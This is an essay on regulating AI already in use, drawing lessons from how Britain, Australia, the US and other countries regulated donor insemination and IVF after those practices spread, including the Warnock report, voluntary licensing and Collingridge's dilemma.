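# Regulating AI that is already in use: lessons from assisted reproduction

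## How assisted reproduction spread before the law caught up

Assisted reproduction covers medical techniques that help people have children without sexual intercourse. The two main ones are artificial insemination, in which a doctor or nurse places semen in a woman's vagina or uterus, and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which laboratory staff fertilise eggs outside the body. Donor conception is the use of sperm, eggs or embryos from someone who will not raise the child. Doctors were offering these treatments before most countries had laws on them, so parliaments wrote rules for something that clinics, patients and a growing number of children already depended on. Late regulation means rules like these, made after a practice has come into widespread use.

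Governments are now in a similar position with artificial intelligence (AI). Companion chatbots, automated hiring systems and general-purpose models inside other products all came into everyday use before legislators had settled how to govern them. Lawmakers eventually regulated fertility treatment with tools including licences, registers, limits on donors and rights to information. Judging whether any of those tools would work on AI that people already rely on requires some knowledge of what fertility doctors were doing, and for how long, before anyone regulated them.

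### The techniques and the people involved

Donor insemination is the older and simpler technique. A doctor transfers a donor's semen into the woman close to the time she ovulates, without surgery or anaesthetic. The donor has to be nearby if the semen is fresh, but a sperm bank can screen frozen semen, store it for years and send it to clinics elsewhere. The first users were mostly couples in which the man was infertile or carried a hereditary disease. Today single women and female couples make up 93% of donor insemination patients in the UK, according to *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), the official statistics of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates British clinics.

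IVF takes more work. Drugs stimulate the woman's ovaries so that several eggs ripen at once, a doctor collects them, and laboratory staff mix them with sperm. Once the fertilised eggs have started to divide, a doctor transfers one or more of these embryos to the uterus, and the clinic can freeze the rest. Egg donation usually uses the same procedure, but one woman provides the eggs and another carries the pregnancy. Courts and parliaments therefore had to ask, for the first time, which of the two is the mother. With embryo donation, neither of the parents who raise the child is genetically related to it.

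Patients and donors consent to donor conception, but the people conceived cannot. Whether they ever learn who the donor was depends on decisions others made before they existed, as the chair pointed out in the Victorian Parliament Law Reform Committee's *Inquiry into Access by Donor-Conceived People to Information about Donors* (2012), which examined the long-term effects of secrecy in Australia.

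### Decades of quiet practice

An early recorded case dates from 1884. A doctor named Pancoast, at Jefferson Medical College in the United States, chloroformed a woman whose husband was infertile and inseminated her with semen from one of his students. He had not asked her. He later told the husband, who decided not to tell his wife. *Disclosing the use of donor gametes to donor-conceived children*, which recounts the story, also quotes a medical journal from more than sixty years ago advising couples to discuss the procedure with their doctor, possibly a religious counsellor, and preferably nobody else. (Gametes are sperm and egg cells.)

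By the 1940s British doctors were doing enough donor insemination to attract official attention. In 1948 the Archbishop of Canterbury published a report recommending that Parliament make the practice a crime, which Parliament did not do. In 1960 a government committee decided that the practice was undesirable and that the authorities should strongly discourage it, but it continued to grow. In 1968 the health minister allowed it within the National Health Service (NHS), and in 1973 a British Medical Association panel proposed that the NHS offer it at accredited centres, though nobody set up a system of accreditation. In 25 years official opinion had moved from prohibition to cautious approval, and clinics still had no legal rules to follow. This history comes from the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984),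 usually called the Warnock report after the committee's chair, the philosopher Mary Warnock.

The secrecy had legal causes as well as social ones. Under British law at the time, a child of donor insemination was illegitimate. The donor could in theory have to pay maintenance, or could ask a court for custody. A couple who registered the husband as the father committed an offence. Everyone involved had a reason to keep quiet, so the doctors' advice to say nothing was not unreasonable.

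Doctors also obtained sperm informally. *The Pandora's box of transparency opened by direct-to-consumer genetic testing* describes how doctors in the 1970s, before the big sperm banks, found donors themselves, often among medical trainees who could produce a fresh sample when needed. Some doctors used their own semen and told the patient it came from an anonymous donor. Consumer DNA tests exposed them many years later.

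One result is that nobody knows how many children were born from donor insemination in this period. For 1982, the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists knew of just over 1,000 pregnancies and at least 780 live births from donor insemination in Britain, and the Warnock report treats these figures as certainly too low. Victoria had the same problem. Its doctors had been inseminating patients with donor sperm since at least the early 1960s, and by some reports since just after the Second World War. (*Gamete and Embryo Donation and Surrogacy in Australia* (Hammarberg, Johnson and Petrillo, 2011) dates the introduction to 1970, perhaps because it is referring to organised programmes.) The Victorian Parliament Law Reform Committee could say only that probably thousands of people were conceived this way before 1988, from around 500 donors at the main hospitals. For the decade after 1988,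 when the law required a register, it reported 2,712 registered births and 586 donors.

Many donor-conceived people could not have helped with the count because they did not know how they had been conceived. The Victorian inquiry cites a European study of 94 sets of parents with donor-conceived children, in which eight sets had told their child by age twelve.

### IVF and the Warnock inquiry

IVF had no such quiet period. British researchers first fertilised human eggs in the laboratory in 1968. Two IVF pregnancies failed, one in Melbourne and one in Britain, before Lesley Brown gave birth to a daughter, Louise, in July 1978. Brown's fallopian tubes were blocked, and repeated surgery had not helped. *The beginning of becoming a human* recounts that police stood guard outside the hospital because the government expected a press frenzy, which did follow.

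Clinics elsewhere copied the method quickly. In Australia, the number of IVF pregnancies that ended in a live birth rose from one in 1980 to 11 in 1981, 30 in 1982 and 97 in 1983. Patients kept coming even though treatment often failed. At Bourn Hall, the clinic of the British pioneers Patrick Steptoe and Robert Edwards, doctors operated on 1,234 women to collect eggs between October 1980 and the end of 1983, and 362 pregnancies followed.

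The British government appointed the Warnock committee in July 1982, four years after Louise Brown's birth. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. According to *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019), Franklin's study of the committee's declassified files, the public worried less about infertile couples than about what scientists might do with embryos. Anti-abortion campaigners also saw the subject as a way to reopen debate on the Abortion Act of 1967. The inquiry covered donor insemination, which had been used in Britain for at least four decades, largely because IVF, a newer and more visible technique, had alarmed people.

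The Warnock committee's report was published on 18 July 1984 (Hansard, 1984). Only six years after the first IVF birth, the committee regarded IVF as an established treatment rather than research. It took arguments for prohibition seriously, including the view that donor insemination introduces a third party into a marriage. But one of its reasons for regulating donor insemination was that the practice would keep growing "with or without official sanction", and that driving it underground could do real harm.

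The report lists 64 recommendations. These are the ones that matter most for donor conception and for the later history:

- Parliament should create a statutory licensing authority with a lay chair. Providing donor insemination without a licence should be an offence, and IVF and egg donation should come under the same type of control.
- Donors should stay anonymous. At 18, the person conceived could learn the donor's ethnic origin and genetic health, but the law granting this should not be retrospective.
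- One donor should father no more than ten children, and clinics should check each donor against a central list.
- A husband who consents to donor insemination should be the child's legal father. The woman who gives birth should be the legal mother, even if the egg came from someone else. The donor should have no parental rights or duties.
- The new authority should consider whether the country needs a central register of births from these techniques.
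- Nobody should keep a human embryo alive outside the body, or do research on it, beyond 14 days after fertilisation.

The committee called the licensing authority by far the most urgent item on the list, since none of the others could have any practical effect without it.

### From report to statute

It took more than six years to get one, mainly because of disagreement over embryo research. In February 1985 members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned such research and required a minister's authorisation for every IVF treatment. Opponents talked until the bill ran out of time. The government held a consultation in 1986 and published its plans in 1987, while a voluntary licensing authority set up by the medical profession inspected clinics. This account comes from the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of the campaign against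 Powell's bill, and is based on a talk by Peter Braude, one of the scientists who lobbied against the bill. It is therefore a participant's version, though the vote and the dates do not depend on his position.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990, and the new regulator, the HFEA, began overseeing sperm donation on 1 August 1991 (*Are UK Policies and Practices for Regulated Donor Insemination Forcing Women...*). The Act largely followed the Warnock committee's recommendations, and most of that framework is still in place (Redhead, Barker and colleagues, 2025, *Warnock and its contested legacy in relation to donor conceived families*). The main exception is donor anonymity, which the UK ended for donations made from April 2005.

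The Australian state of Victoria passed the world's first law regulating assisted reproduction in 1984, but the law did not take effect until July 1988. Sweden passed its own Act shortly after Victoria did and had it in force by March 1985.

| Place | In use before the law | First main law | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Donor insemination by the 1940s; IVF births from 1978 | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, in operation from August 1991 | Clinics, donation and storage of gametes, creation of embryos, embryo research |
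| Sweden | Donor insemination in hospitals by the 1970s | Insemination Act 1984, in force March 1985 | Donor insemination under medical supervision; access to the donor's identity for the person conceived |
| Victoria (Australia) | Donor insemination by the early 1960s; IVF births from 1980 | Infertility (Medical Procedures) Act 1984, in force July 1988 | Approval of IVF hospitals, counselling, records of donors and births |
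| Netherlands | Donor insemination in clinics by 1980 | Donor data Act 2002, in force June 2004 | Central storage of donors' details; access for the people conceived |
| France | Organised semen banks from 1973 | Bioethics laws of July 1994 | Authorised centres, unpaid and anonymous donation, eligibility for treatment |
| United States | Donor insemination recorded in 1884, an accepted medical practice by the 1960s | No comprehensive national law; a federal Act of 1992 covers one part | Reporting of clinics' success rates; states regulate the rest unevenly |

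The laws counted as "first main law" differ widely in scope. The British Act created a licensing system for a whole field, while the Dutch one dealt mainly with information about donors. Sweden and France made opposite choices about donor anonymity. Franklin calls American legislation a patchwork of state-level rules. It is a little surprising that the United States has the thinnest national law, since it has the oldest recorded case in the table.

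### The scale today

IVF use in the UK grew under regulation. In 2024, about 53,000 patients had IVF and about 21,400 babies were born as a result, or 1 in 31 of all births, up from 1 in 65 in 2004. *House of Lords debate* (2026), a parliamentary briefing by the regulator, the HFEA, puts the share at 1 in 32 and the number of IVF patients at just over 6,000 in 1991 and more than 52,000 in 2023.

That last comparison greatly overstates the growth because the 1991 figure covers only the months from August, when the data begin, as the HFEA notes on its public dashboard. The HFEA's statistical release uses a fairer starting point of around 19,000 patients in the early 1990s, which means the number of patients has almost tripled rather than grown nearly ninefold.

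In 2024, 1 in 137 UK births came from donated eggs, sperm or embryos. About 2,660 patients had donor insemination that year, resulting in about 760 babies. Its use is declining, partly because more people who need donor sperm now go straight to IVF. In the United States, clinics reported 449,772 IVF cycles for 2024 and more than 100,000 babies, a national record according to the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026).

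In the 1990s, a typical British fertility clinic belonged either to the NHS or to the doctors who worked in it. Most clinics are now private, and many belong to larger commercial groups. The HFEA reports that patients or other private payers fund 73% of treatment.

### Developers, deployers and general-purpose models

In AI, the developer is whoever makes a system, and the deployer is whoever uses it on or for other people. If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the developer and the employer is the deployer. The applicants are neither, and they may not know the system exists. One company can fill both roles, for example by building a chatbot and offering it to the public as a companion.

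A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks and that companies build into many products. Large language models, which write text in response to instructions, are the best-known kind. The same model might answer customers' questions for a bank and generate the replies in a companion app, under two brand names. Its developer may never deal with the people who use either product, and the bank may know little about how the developer trained it.

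## What counts as already deployed, and whether the comparison with AI holds

Many AI products now on sale could be withdrawn without anyone missing them. Others have become part of people's lives or of how an office runs, and a rule that suits one kind of product may be far too harsh or too weak for the other. The comparison with fertility treatment only makes sense for AI that people rely on.

### Available and entrenched practices

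A practice is entrenched when users, suppliers or institutions depend on it and would lose a lot if it stopped or changed. If a practice is merely available, people may use it often but would lose little if it disappeared. In 1884 donor insemination was barely available, and a ban would have troubled almost nobody. A century later, British couples were having hundreds of children a year this way, and donors had given sperm on the understanding that they would stay anonymous.

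The number of users is a poor measure of how much people depend on a technology. Millions of people might play with an image generator and hardly mind when it closes, while a few thousand dialysis patients cannot do without their machines.

Entrenchment also depends on which change someone proposes. Shutting the sperm banks in 1984 would have left infertile couples without treatment, whereas making clinics record each donor's name would mostly have added paperwork. Donor insemination was much more entrenched against a ban than against record-keeping. Anyone who argues that an AI system is too embedded to regulate should therefore say which regulation they mean.

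Practices become hard to change for different reasons. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists market dominance, infrastructure and institutional routines as factors that make a technology's path hard to reverse. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) adds users' habits and the social practices that develop around a product. Donor insemination needed very little equipment, so it depended little on infrastructure. It was hard to change because people had already relied on it, including parents who had never told their children they were donor-conceived and donors who expected to stay anonymous.

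### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, published the best-known account of why laws come late. Early in a technology's life, a government could easily change its course but does not know enough about the harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are clear, but by then people and companies depend on the technology. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote, in a passage that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies to AI.

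Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. According to Genus and Stirling's 2018 review of his work, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he expected trouble from technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power and the American space shuttle. He thought a system of many small units was far easier to change than one with a few very large ones.

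Donor insemination fits the dilemma only partly. The harm to the people conceived did take decades to show, because they had to grow up before they could ask who the donor was. But time alone would not have revealed it, because the practice was secret and the records were poor. Similarly, if AI hiring software turns down applicants who never learn that it exists, the public may learn very little about it even after years of use.

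Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed. He advised keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, and continuing to monitor technologies after they become entrenched. The history of regulation is also more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering forty years of environmental and safety regulation in rich democracies, argues that where people understand how a harm comes about, supporters of regulation often lose the first round or two and then catch up. For example, millions of polluting cars were already on the road when governments began cleaning them up.

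The article adds that regulation that catches up later counts as a success only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible. Donor conception does badly on that test because many people conceived before the registers began have no official record to consult, and no later law can create one.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could get a real say. This gap matters for donor insemination because the people with most at stake were children, or not yet born, when the main decisions were made.

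### Three kinds of AI already in use

"Artificial intelligence" is too broad a category for testing the comparison. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many activities with different risks. Rules written for everything under that name tend to cover too much or too little. Three narrower practices are easier to examine.

Companion chatbots are programs that people talk to for friendship, romance or comfort. The people who depend on them are mainly their users. Someone who has confided in one for a year can switch to a competitor, but the new program will not have that history. The British government was treating chatbots as a current problem by the start of 2026. Lord Leong, speaking for the government on 8 January, said the Technology Secretary had urged Ofcom, the communications regulator, to use its existing powers to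 make chatbots covered by the Online Safety Act safe for children. He added that Ofcom could fine companies up to 10% of revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026).

Automated hiring systems sort, score or reject job applicants. The employer depends on the software, especially if it receives more applications than its staff could read, but the applicants may gain nothing from it. Lord Leong told peers that data protection and equality law already protect people when AI systems help decide who gets a job, credit or a service. That is true, but an applicant who does not know that software rejected them is unlikely to complain.

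General-purpose models inside other products are the hardest of the three to see from outside. Governments are among the users. Lord Leong said that American companies were the main providers of the most advanced models and that Britain had signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere to ensure "resilient access". This suggests that ministers think Britain could not easily do without these models. *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban* (Rundle, 2026) reported that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 and directed agencies to cut ties with it. The order implies that agencies already had ties with Anthropic, but not how hard it was to cut them.

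| Practice | Who would bear the cost of stopping it | What makes it hard to change | Who may be affected without agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor conception | Patients, clinics | Existing families; promises to donors | The people conceived |
| Companion chatbots | Users, suppliers | Habit and attachment | Mostly nobody beyond the users, though some users are children |
| Automated hiring | Employers, software suppliers | Office routines, contracts, reduced staff | Job applicants |
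| General-purpose models in other products | Businesses and agencies that built on the model | Few large suppliers, data centres, software written around one model | Customers, and people about whom the product helps make decisions |

General-purpose models look the hardest to change by Collingridge's criteria, because they need enormous capital spending and specialised infrastructure, and a few companies supply the strongest ones. Companion chatbots are closer to donor insemination, because the main obstacle to changing them is the feelings and expectations people have developed. A companion app that runs on another company's general-purpose model can have both problems.

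### The argument from Warnock to AI

Several people have proposed the Warnock committee as a model for governing AI. Verity Harding, who was a political adviser to Britain's deputy prime minister and then global head of policy at Google DeepMind, made the case at length in *AI Needs You* (2024). Her publisher, Princeton University Press, presents the book's three precedents, the space race, IVF and the internet, as an alternative to the usual comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. Harding argues that a public inquiry into IVF drew clear moral lines, that Parliament turned them into law, and that the resulting certainty encouraged investment.

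A different Harding, the Conservative peer Baroness Harding of Winscombe, raised the idea in a parliamentary debate on 8 January 2026. In her speech, reported in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), she credited the Warnock committee with settling public opinion on what ought to be done, as opposed to what could be done. She praised the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, but said its work was scientific and did not address what the models *should* do. She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to work on that. Lord Leong did not take up the suggestion in his reply to the debate.

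On 26 January she asked whether the government would consider a similar commission for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence across all domains. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answered that the AI Security Institute already worked with other research institutes on the implications for society and the economy. According to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the minister said this approach was "bearing great fruit", but she did not say whether the government would consider a commission.

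Three days later, in a debate on whether to seek an international moratorium on superintelligence, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath repeated the argument and added that Warnock's framework had become a national competitive advantage. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable but supported a commission, possibly hosted by the Alan Turing Institute. Lord Clement-Jones reminded the House that its own committee on AI had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier, and regretted that nobody had followed it (all three speeches are in Hansard, 2026). In closing, the minister again said that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and did not mention a commission (Westminster Brief transcript).

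Narrower or looser versions of the idea exist. In September 2025 the British government launched a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, which advises the medicines regulator, according to the Health Research Authority (HRA, 2025). In the United States, Senators Ted Cruz and Raphael Warnock (no relation to Mary Warnock) introduced a bill in July 2026 to create a Commission on Human Dignity. The commission would advise Congress on the ethics of AI and other new technologies but have no regulatory powers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*. A committee summary compares it to earlier American bioethics commissions.

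The British argument, put together from these speeches and Verity Harding's book, seems to rest on five claims:

- The Warnock committee answered the moral questions before the technology arrived.
- Its report settled the public debate.
- The law that followed helped British science and medicine to prosper.
- One country can do this for a technology that the whole world uses.
- AI is now roughly where embryology was in 1982.

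### What the committee did early and what it did late

Lord Hunt said Warnock had thought through the moral question "before, not after, the technology was available". This is true of one of the committee's recommendations, the 14-day limit on embryo research. Under the law that followed, the limit comes sooner if the primitive streak, an early sign that the embryo is starting to form a body, appears before day 14.

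Baroness Harding and Lord Hunt both said that embryos at the time could survive in the laboratory for only about two days. The usual figure is about seven. Greely (2022) writes in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* that for most of the past forty years nobody could keep an embryo alive for longer than that. The higher figure does not weaken their argument, because the 14-day limit was still well beyond what any laboratory could do.

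The committee avoided Collingridge's dilemma partly because it did not need to predict any harms. It had to decide how much protection a human embryo deserves, and people could argue about that without knowing what researchers would later discover. The 14-day limit was also easy to impose because no laboratory had to stop anything it was doing. Warnock wrote in 2017 that the number could have been slightly different, but that a workable law needed a fixed one. In an interview quoted by BioEdge, she called the cut-off the only reason the measure got through Parliament.

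The 14-day limit began to restrict research in practice only around 2016, when researchers managed to grow human embryos for 13 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, reported in 2026 that laboratories were destroying embryos at 14 days because the law required it, and that the HFEA itself recommended a longer limit. The council's review then found a strong case for extending the limit to at most 30 days, under strict conditions.

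Calum MacKellar of the Scottish Council on Human Bioethics objected to this kind of change in 2016, arguing that Britain cannot keep banning research while it is useless and then legalise it once it becomes useful (quoted in Biopolitical Times' *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*). This seems a fair warning about any limit that lawmakers set before anyone wants to cross it. Such a limit is easy to pass, but its early success is weak evidence that it will survive once someone wants to do what it forbids.

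IVF and donor insemination were both already in ordinary use when the committee considered treatment. Warnock recalled, in a remark Biopolitical Times also quotes, that the committee quickly decided to let IVF "continue, but subject to regulation". Baroness Harding's remark that Warnock started work "long before many of the developments were really possible" is reasonable for embryo research but misleading about fertility treatment.

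### Whether the report settled the debate and helped the industry

The debate continued for years after the report. Within a year, members of Parliament had voted for Enoch Powell's bill against embryo research, and Parliament did not pass the law the committee wanted until 1990. That legal framework has lasted well except on donor anonymity, the question that mattered most to many donor-conceived people. The Nuffield Council credits the report's ethical foundations for the framework's durability.

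The economic claim is harder to judge. Lord Holmes, another peer who has recommended the Warnock model for AI, credits the committee with making IVF a normal and welcome part of life (Holmes, in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*). IVF grew under British regulation, but it also grew in the United States, which has much less national law on it. Britain's experience is decent evidence that regulation need not stop an industry from growing, but not that regulation made it grow. The claim is more plausible for embryo research, because Parliament had come close to banning it and scientists gained a great deal from clear legal permission.

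### One country and nine years

Williams, in *Book Review*, agrees with Verity Harding that people and governments should set the limits on AI, but asks how much one country's experience can teach about a global industry. He also worries about how long Britain took to regulate assisted reproduction.

The record on the first point is mixed. Most countries that allow embryo research have adopted the 14-day limit, according to the Nuffield Council, so one national inquiry can influence laws far away. Rules on donors did not spread in the same way. Sweden and France, for example, made opposite choices on anonymity. Countries may have found it easier to agree on embryo research because the limit placed little burden on anyone at the time.

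Nine years passed between the government appointing the committee and the HFEA starting work. The basic techniques of IVF and donor insemination stayed recognisable during that time, but AI is unlikely to change so little over a similar period. An inquiry that ran from 2017 to 2026 would have started before ChatGPT was released.

A commission could still avoid much of this problem by working on questions that change slowly rather than on detailed technical standards, which would date much faster. For example, it could consider whether an employer may reject someone without any human looking at the application, or whether a company may design a chatbot to make a lonely teenager feel guilty about logging off. The answers don't depend much on which model is used.

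### Which of the two cases AI resembles

Whether the comparison holds depends on the kind of AI. Superintelligence is still only a goal, so it has something in common with the 14-day-old laboratory embryo of 1984. The three test cases are much more like donor conception, because people already use and depend on them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) likewise notes that many risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, became apparent only after wide deployment.

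The British proposals for a commission have mostly been about superintelligence. A commission with that remit might do useful work, but it would not cover chatbots that people become attached to or AI that rejects job applicants. The government's preference for regulating at the point of use does address existing products. It is also closer to the Warnock model than some of its critics suggest, since fertility law mostly regulates clinics, where patients encounter the technology.

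Regulating AI by sector is difficult because many products share a supplier. If ten companies build on the same model, ten sector regulators might each examine one product, and none would have clear responsibility for the model itself. Lord Clement-Jones asked on 8 January whether the approach gave "a free pass to general AI developers", and Lord Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. Sperm banks are the nearest equivalent in fertility treatment, since one donor's sperm can go to several clinics.

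Even for superintelligence, the comparison with the 14-day limit is weaker than it looks. When the limit became law, no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long. Lord Hunt himself said that AI companies are explicitly aiming for superintelligence and racing each other towards it. A ban would interfere with their plans immediately, so it would meet resistance that the embryo limit avoided for about thirty years. This is a reason to expect a ban to be harder to achieve than the embryo limit was, though not an argument against having one.

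### The main likenesses and differences

Donor conception and AI are most alike on the demand side. Individuals and organisations wanted the service and got it before legislators had decided how to regulate it. Commercial suppliers now meet most of that demand in both fields. The benefits also tend to come before the harms, which often fall on different people. A couple had their baby within a year or so, and the child might start asking about the donor twenty years later. An employer saves time on the day it installs hiring software, while any unfairness falls on applicants who had no part in choosing it. This likeness is weaker for companion chatbots, whose users mostly chose them.

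Assisted reproduction and AI differ most in how easily rules can be enforced. A fertility clinic has an address, a laboratory and doctors who could lose their right to practise, and there are few enough clinics for inspectors to visit them all. Software has none of these by default. A small company can launch a chatbot in many countries at once without opening an office in any of them, and copying a program costs almost nothing. British regulators would often be dealing with a developer in the United States. Any scheme to license AI developers would therefore need some other means of enforcement.

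Software also changes far more often than a clinic does. An inspector who visits a laboratory in March and returns in June will probably find much the same equipment and procedures. In that time, an AI developer may have replaced its model, and the businesses that use the model may not know exactly what has changed.

This last difference can also help regulators. Nobody can change a child's donor after conception, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct a fault for every customer in one update. It can't do this for copies that people have downloaded and run themselves. In Collingridge's terms, the control cost may be low even for a product that would be expensive to withdraw. However, an update doesn't help applicants who were already rejected because of an earlier version.

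## Voluntary licensing and professional self-regulation

In the second half of the 1980s, while Parliament debated embryo research, the medical profession had already appointed inspectors for British IVF clinics, though no law required clinics to admit them. Voluntary schemes like this often appear before legislation. Some help prepare for it, while others take its place for decades. Six AI companies signed up to a similar arrangement in September 2026.

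### Codes, voluntary licences and laws

Voluntary licensing is approval and inspection run by a profession or industry, with no legal penalty for staying out. A clinic applies, inspectors visit, and the scheme approves or rejects it, much as a state regulator would. But a clinic that is rejected or never applies can legally carry on treating patients, which would be an offence under statutory licensing.

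A code of conduct describes how members of a profession should behave, usually without anyone checking beforehand that they do. Ireland relied on one for years. *The evolution of health policy guidelines for assisted reproduction* compares two editions of the Irish Medical Council's ethical guide, which had 162 words on assisted reproduction in 2004 and 149 in 2009. The 2004 edition did not mention accreditation. The 2009 edition said that suitably qualified professionals should provide these services in appropriate facilities, with regular audits, but did not specify who would decide which professionals and facilities qualified. An official commission had already recommended a statutory regulator, but Ireland did not pass a law creating one until 2024.

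### The Voluntary Licensing Authority

The Medical Research Council (MRC), which funds research with public money, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG) founded Britain's Voluntary Licensing Authority (VLA) in March 1985. The timing, only a month after the vote for Enoch Powell's bill, suggests that doctors and scientists wanted to show that somebody was in charge, although the Warnock report had also called for a licensing body.

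AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, a catalogue entry for some of the authority's papers, describes the authority as an interim measure until the government legislated. The authority offered two licences, one for treating infertile patients and one for research on human gametes and embryos. A centre applied with details of any research it planned. Members then normally visited the centre and decided whether to approve it.

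The members included lay people as well as doctors and scientists, and the chair, Mary Donaldson, was a former Lord Mayor of London. Their guidelines adopted Warnock's 14-day limit on embryo research and set a maximum of three embryos per transfer, or four in exceptional cases, because triplets and quadruplets are dangerous for the mother and the babies.

The authority was cheap to run. It cost £82,000 in 1985–86 and expected to spend £79,000 the following year, according to Hansard (1986). When an MP asked how much of this was public money, the minister, George Walden, could not say exactly, because the RCOG had agreed to pay a share but nobody had settled how much. The MRC was publicly funded, so taxpayers were presumably paying for a good part of the profession's self-regulation.

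The VLA could do little to a centre that ignored it beyond refusing approval and leaving it off the public list of approved centres in the VLA's annual report. That would probably have mattered to a scientist hoping for an MRC grant, but a private clinic with a long waiting list had less to fear. The authority seems to have turned some applicants away, because in 1999 the RCOG's archivists and administrators agreed to destroy the unsuccessful applications. This makes it hard to find out how many there were, or what the rejected centres did next.

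The scheme, which dealt with IVF and embryos, also left out donor insemination on its own, although the Warnock committee had wanted that licensed too.

By December 1989 the VLA had become the Interim Licensing Authority. When the MP Dave Nellist asked that month which establishments offered IVF, the health minister Virginia Bottomley referred him to the authority's annual report (Hansard, 1989). The government was by then relying on a voluntary body for basic information about the field.

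The law that replaced the VLA kept much of its design. UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* provides for licences for treatment, storage and research, so it kept both of the VLA's licences and added a third. It also added prohibitions, which no professional body could have imposed. The HFEA inspects a clinic before licensing it, as the VLA normally did, but it can also revoke the licence a clinic needs to operate, as *A comparison of assisted human reproduction (AHR) regulation in Ireland* explains. British clinics therefore had several years of practice at applying for licences and being inspected before either became compulsory.

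### Self-regulation in the United States

The United States has never had an equivalent of the HFEA. The Fertility Clinic Success Rate and Certification Act of 1992 requires clinics to report their pregnancy rates to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which publishes them. If a clinic fails to report, the CDC names it as a non-reporter, but the Act imposes little penalty beyond that. The Act also required the CDC to develop a model programme for certifying embryo laboratories, but states did not have to adopt it. Published success rates help patients choose a clinic, but they don't show whether a clinic has mixed up embryos, and a clinic can improve its rates by turning away patients with poor chances.

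Professional bodies are supposed to cover the rest. Private organisations such as the College of American Pathologists visit clinics every few years to accredit them, and medical societies publish guidelines. In *The New Abortion*, Fox and Ziegler (2025) describe compliance with both as optional and unenforced. They argue that no authority meaningfully polices clinics that fertilise a patient's eggs with the wrong sperm or give one couple's embryos to someone else. Courts are often reluctant to treat such mistakes as serious harms.

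The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Assisted Reproductive Technology (ART) Oversight* calls the field highly regulated. State boards license doctors and can revoke their licenses, the Food and Drug Administration oversees the screening of donated eggs and sperm, and another federal agency checks the quality of laboratory testing. All of this is true, but each regulator oversees only part of what a clinic does. Medical boards license doctors, for example, but the person who mislabels a dish may be a laboratory scientist.

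Fox and Ziegler find that the law is missing because for decades neither side of the abortion fight wanted to talk about IVF, whereas most scholars have blamed the polarisation of that fight. Anti-abortion groups disliked the destruction of embryos but struggled to campaign against a treatment that makes babies, and worried that trying would hurt their effort to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision protecting abortion. Abortion-rights groups worried that rules for IVF might restrict access to both IVF and abortion. This shared silence ended after the court overturned *Roe* in 2022. Fox and Ziegler now propose a federal law that would stop states from banning IVF, license clinics and sperm and egg banks, and require more openness about results.

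In *The Past Is Prologue*, a reply to their article, Mutcherson (2025) calls these proposals politically naive. She doubts that states will ban IVF, because the public associates it with white, married and fairly wealthy patients, whom American lawmakers have usually protected. She also thinks a federal law could do harm "under a political regime hostile to reproductive autonomy", and prefers to work through the states. The ASRM gives a good example of what she fears. Italy's Law 40 of 2004 allowed doctors to fertilise only three eggs, required them to transfer every resulting embryo at once, and banned freezing embryos. Multiple births rose, and the courts dismantled the law over the following decade.

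Mutcherson has a strong argument about who would write an American licensing law in the present climate, but it doesn't make optional guidelines any better at catching mistakes. The problem in Italy was what the law required of doctors, and a licensing system need not include the same requirements. The ASRM itself speaks well of the regulatory frameworks in Britain and Australia.

### Australia and the Monash IVF errors

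In Australia, the industry ran the accreditation of IVF clinics. A committee of the Fertility Society of Australia and New Zealand wrote a code of practice, and private certification firms audited clinics against it. The scheme was only partly voluntary, because federal law on embryos restricted IVF to accredited centres. Some states added their own laws.

In April 2025 Monash IVF, one of Australia's largest providers, disclosed that its Brisbane clinic had transferred one patient's embryo to another woman, who had given birth to the child. In June it disclosed a second error, in which a Melbourne clinic had given a woman an embryo of her own when the treatment plan called for her partner's. The chief executive resigned within days.

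Health ministers ordered a quick review and in September 2025 agreed to move accreditation to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, a government agency. The errors alone do not show that industry accreditation was to blame, since laboratories make mistakes under every system and Victoria, where the second error happened, already had a fertility statute. It was harder to defend letting a committee of the clinics' own professional society decide whether clinics were safe.

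### When a voluntary scheme leads to a law

A statute replaced Britain's voluntary licensing scheme after six years, while the United States has relied on professional self-regulation in place of a general law for decades. A handful of countries is too few to prove why the outcomes differed, but the differences between the countries are suggestive.

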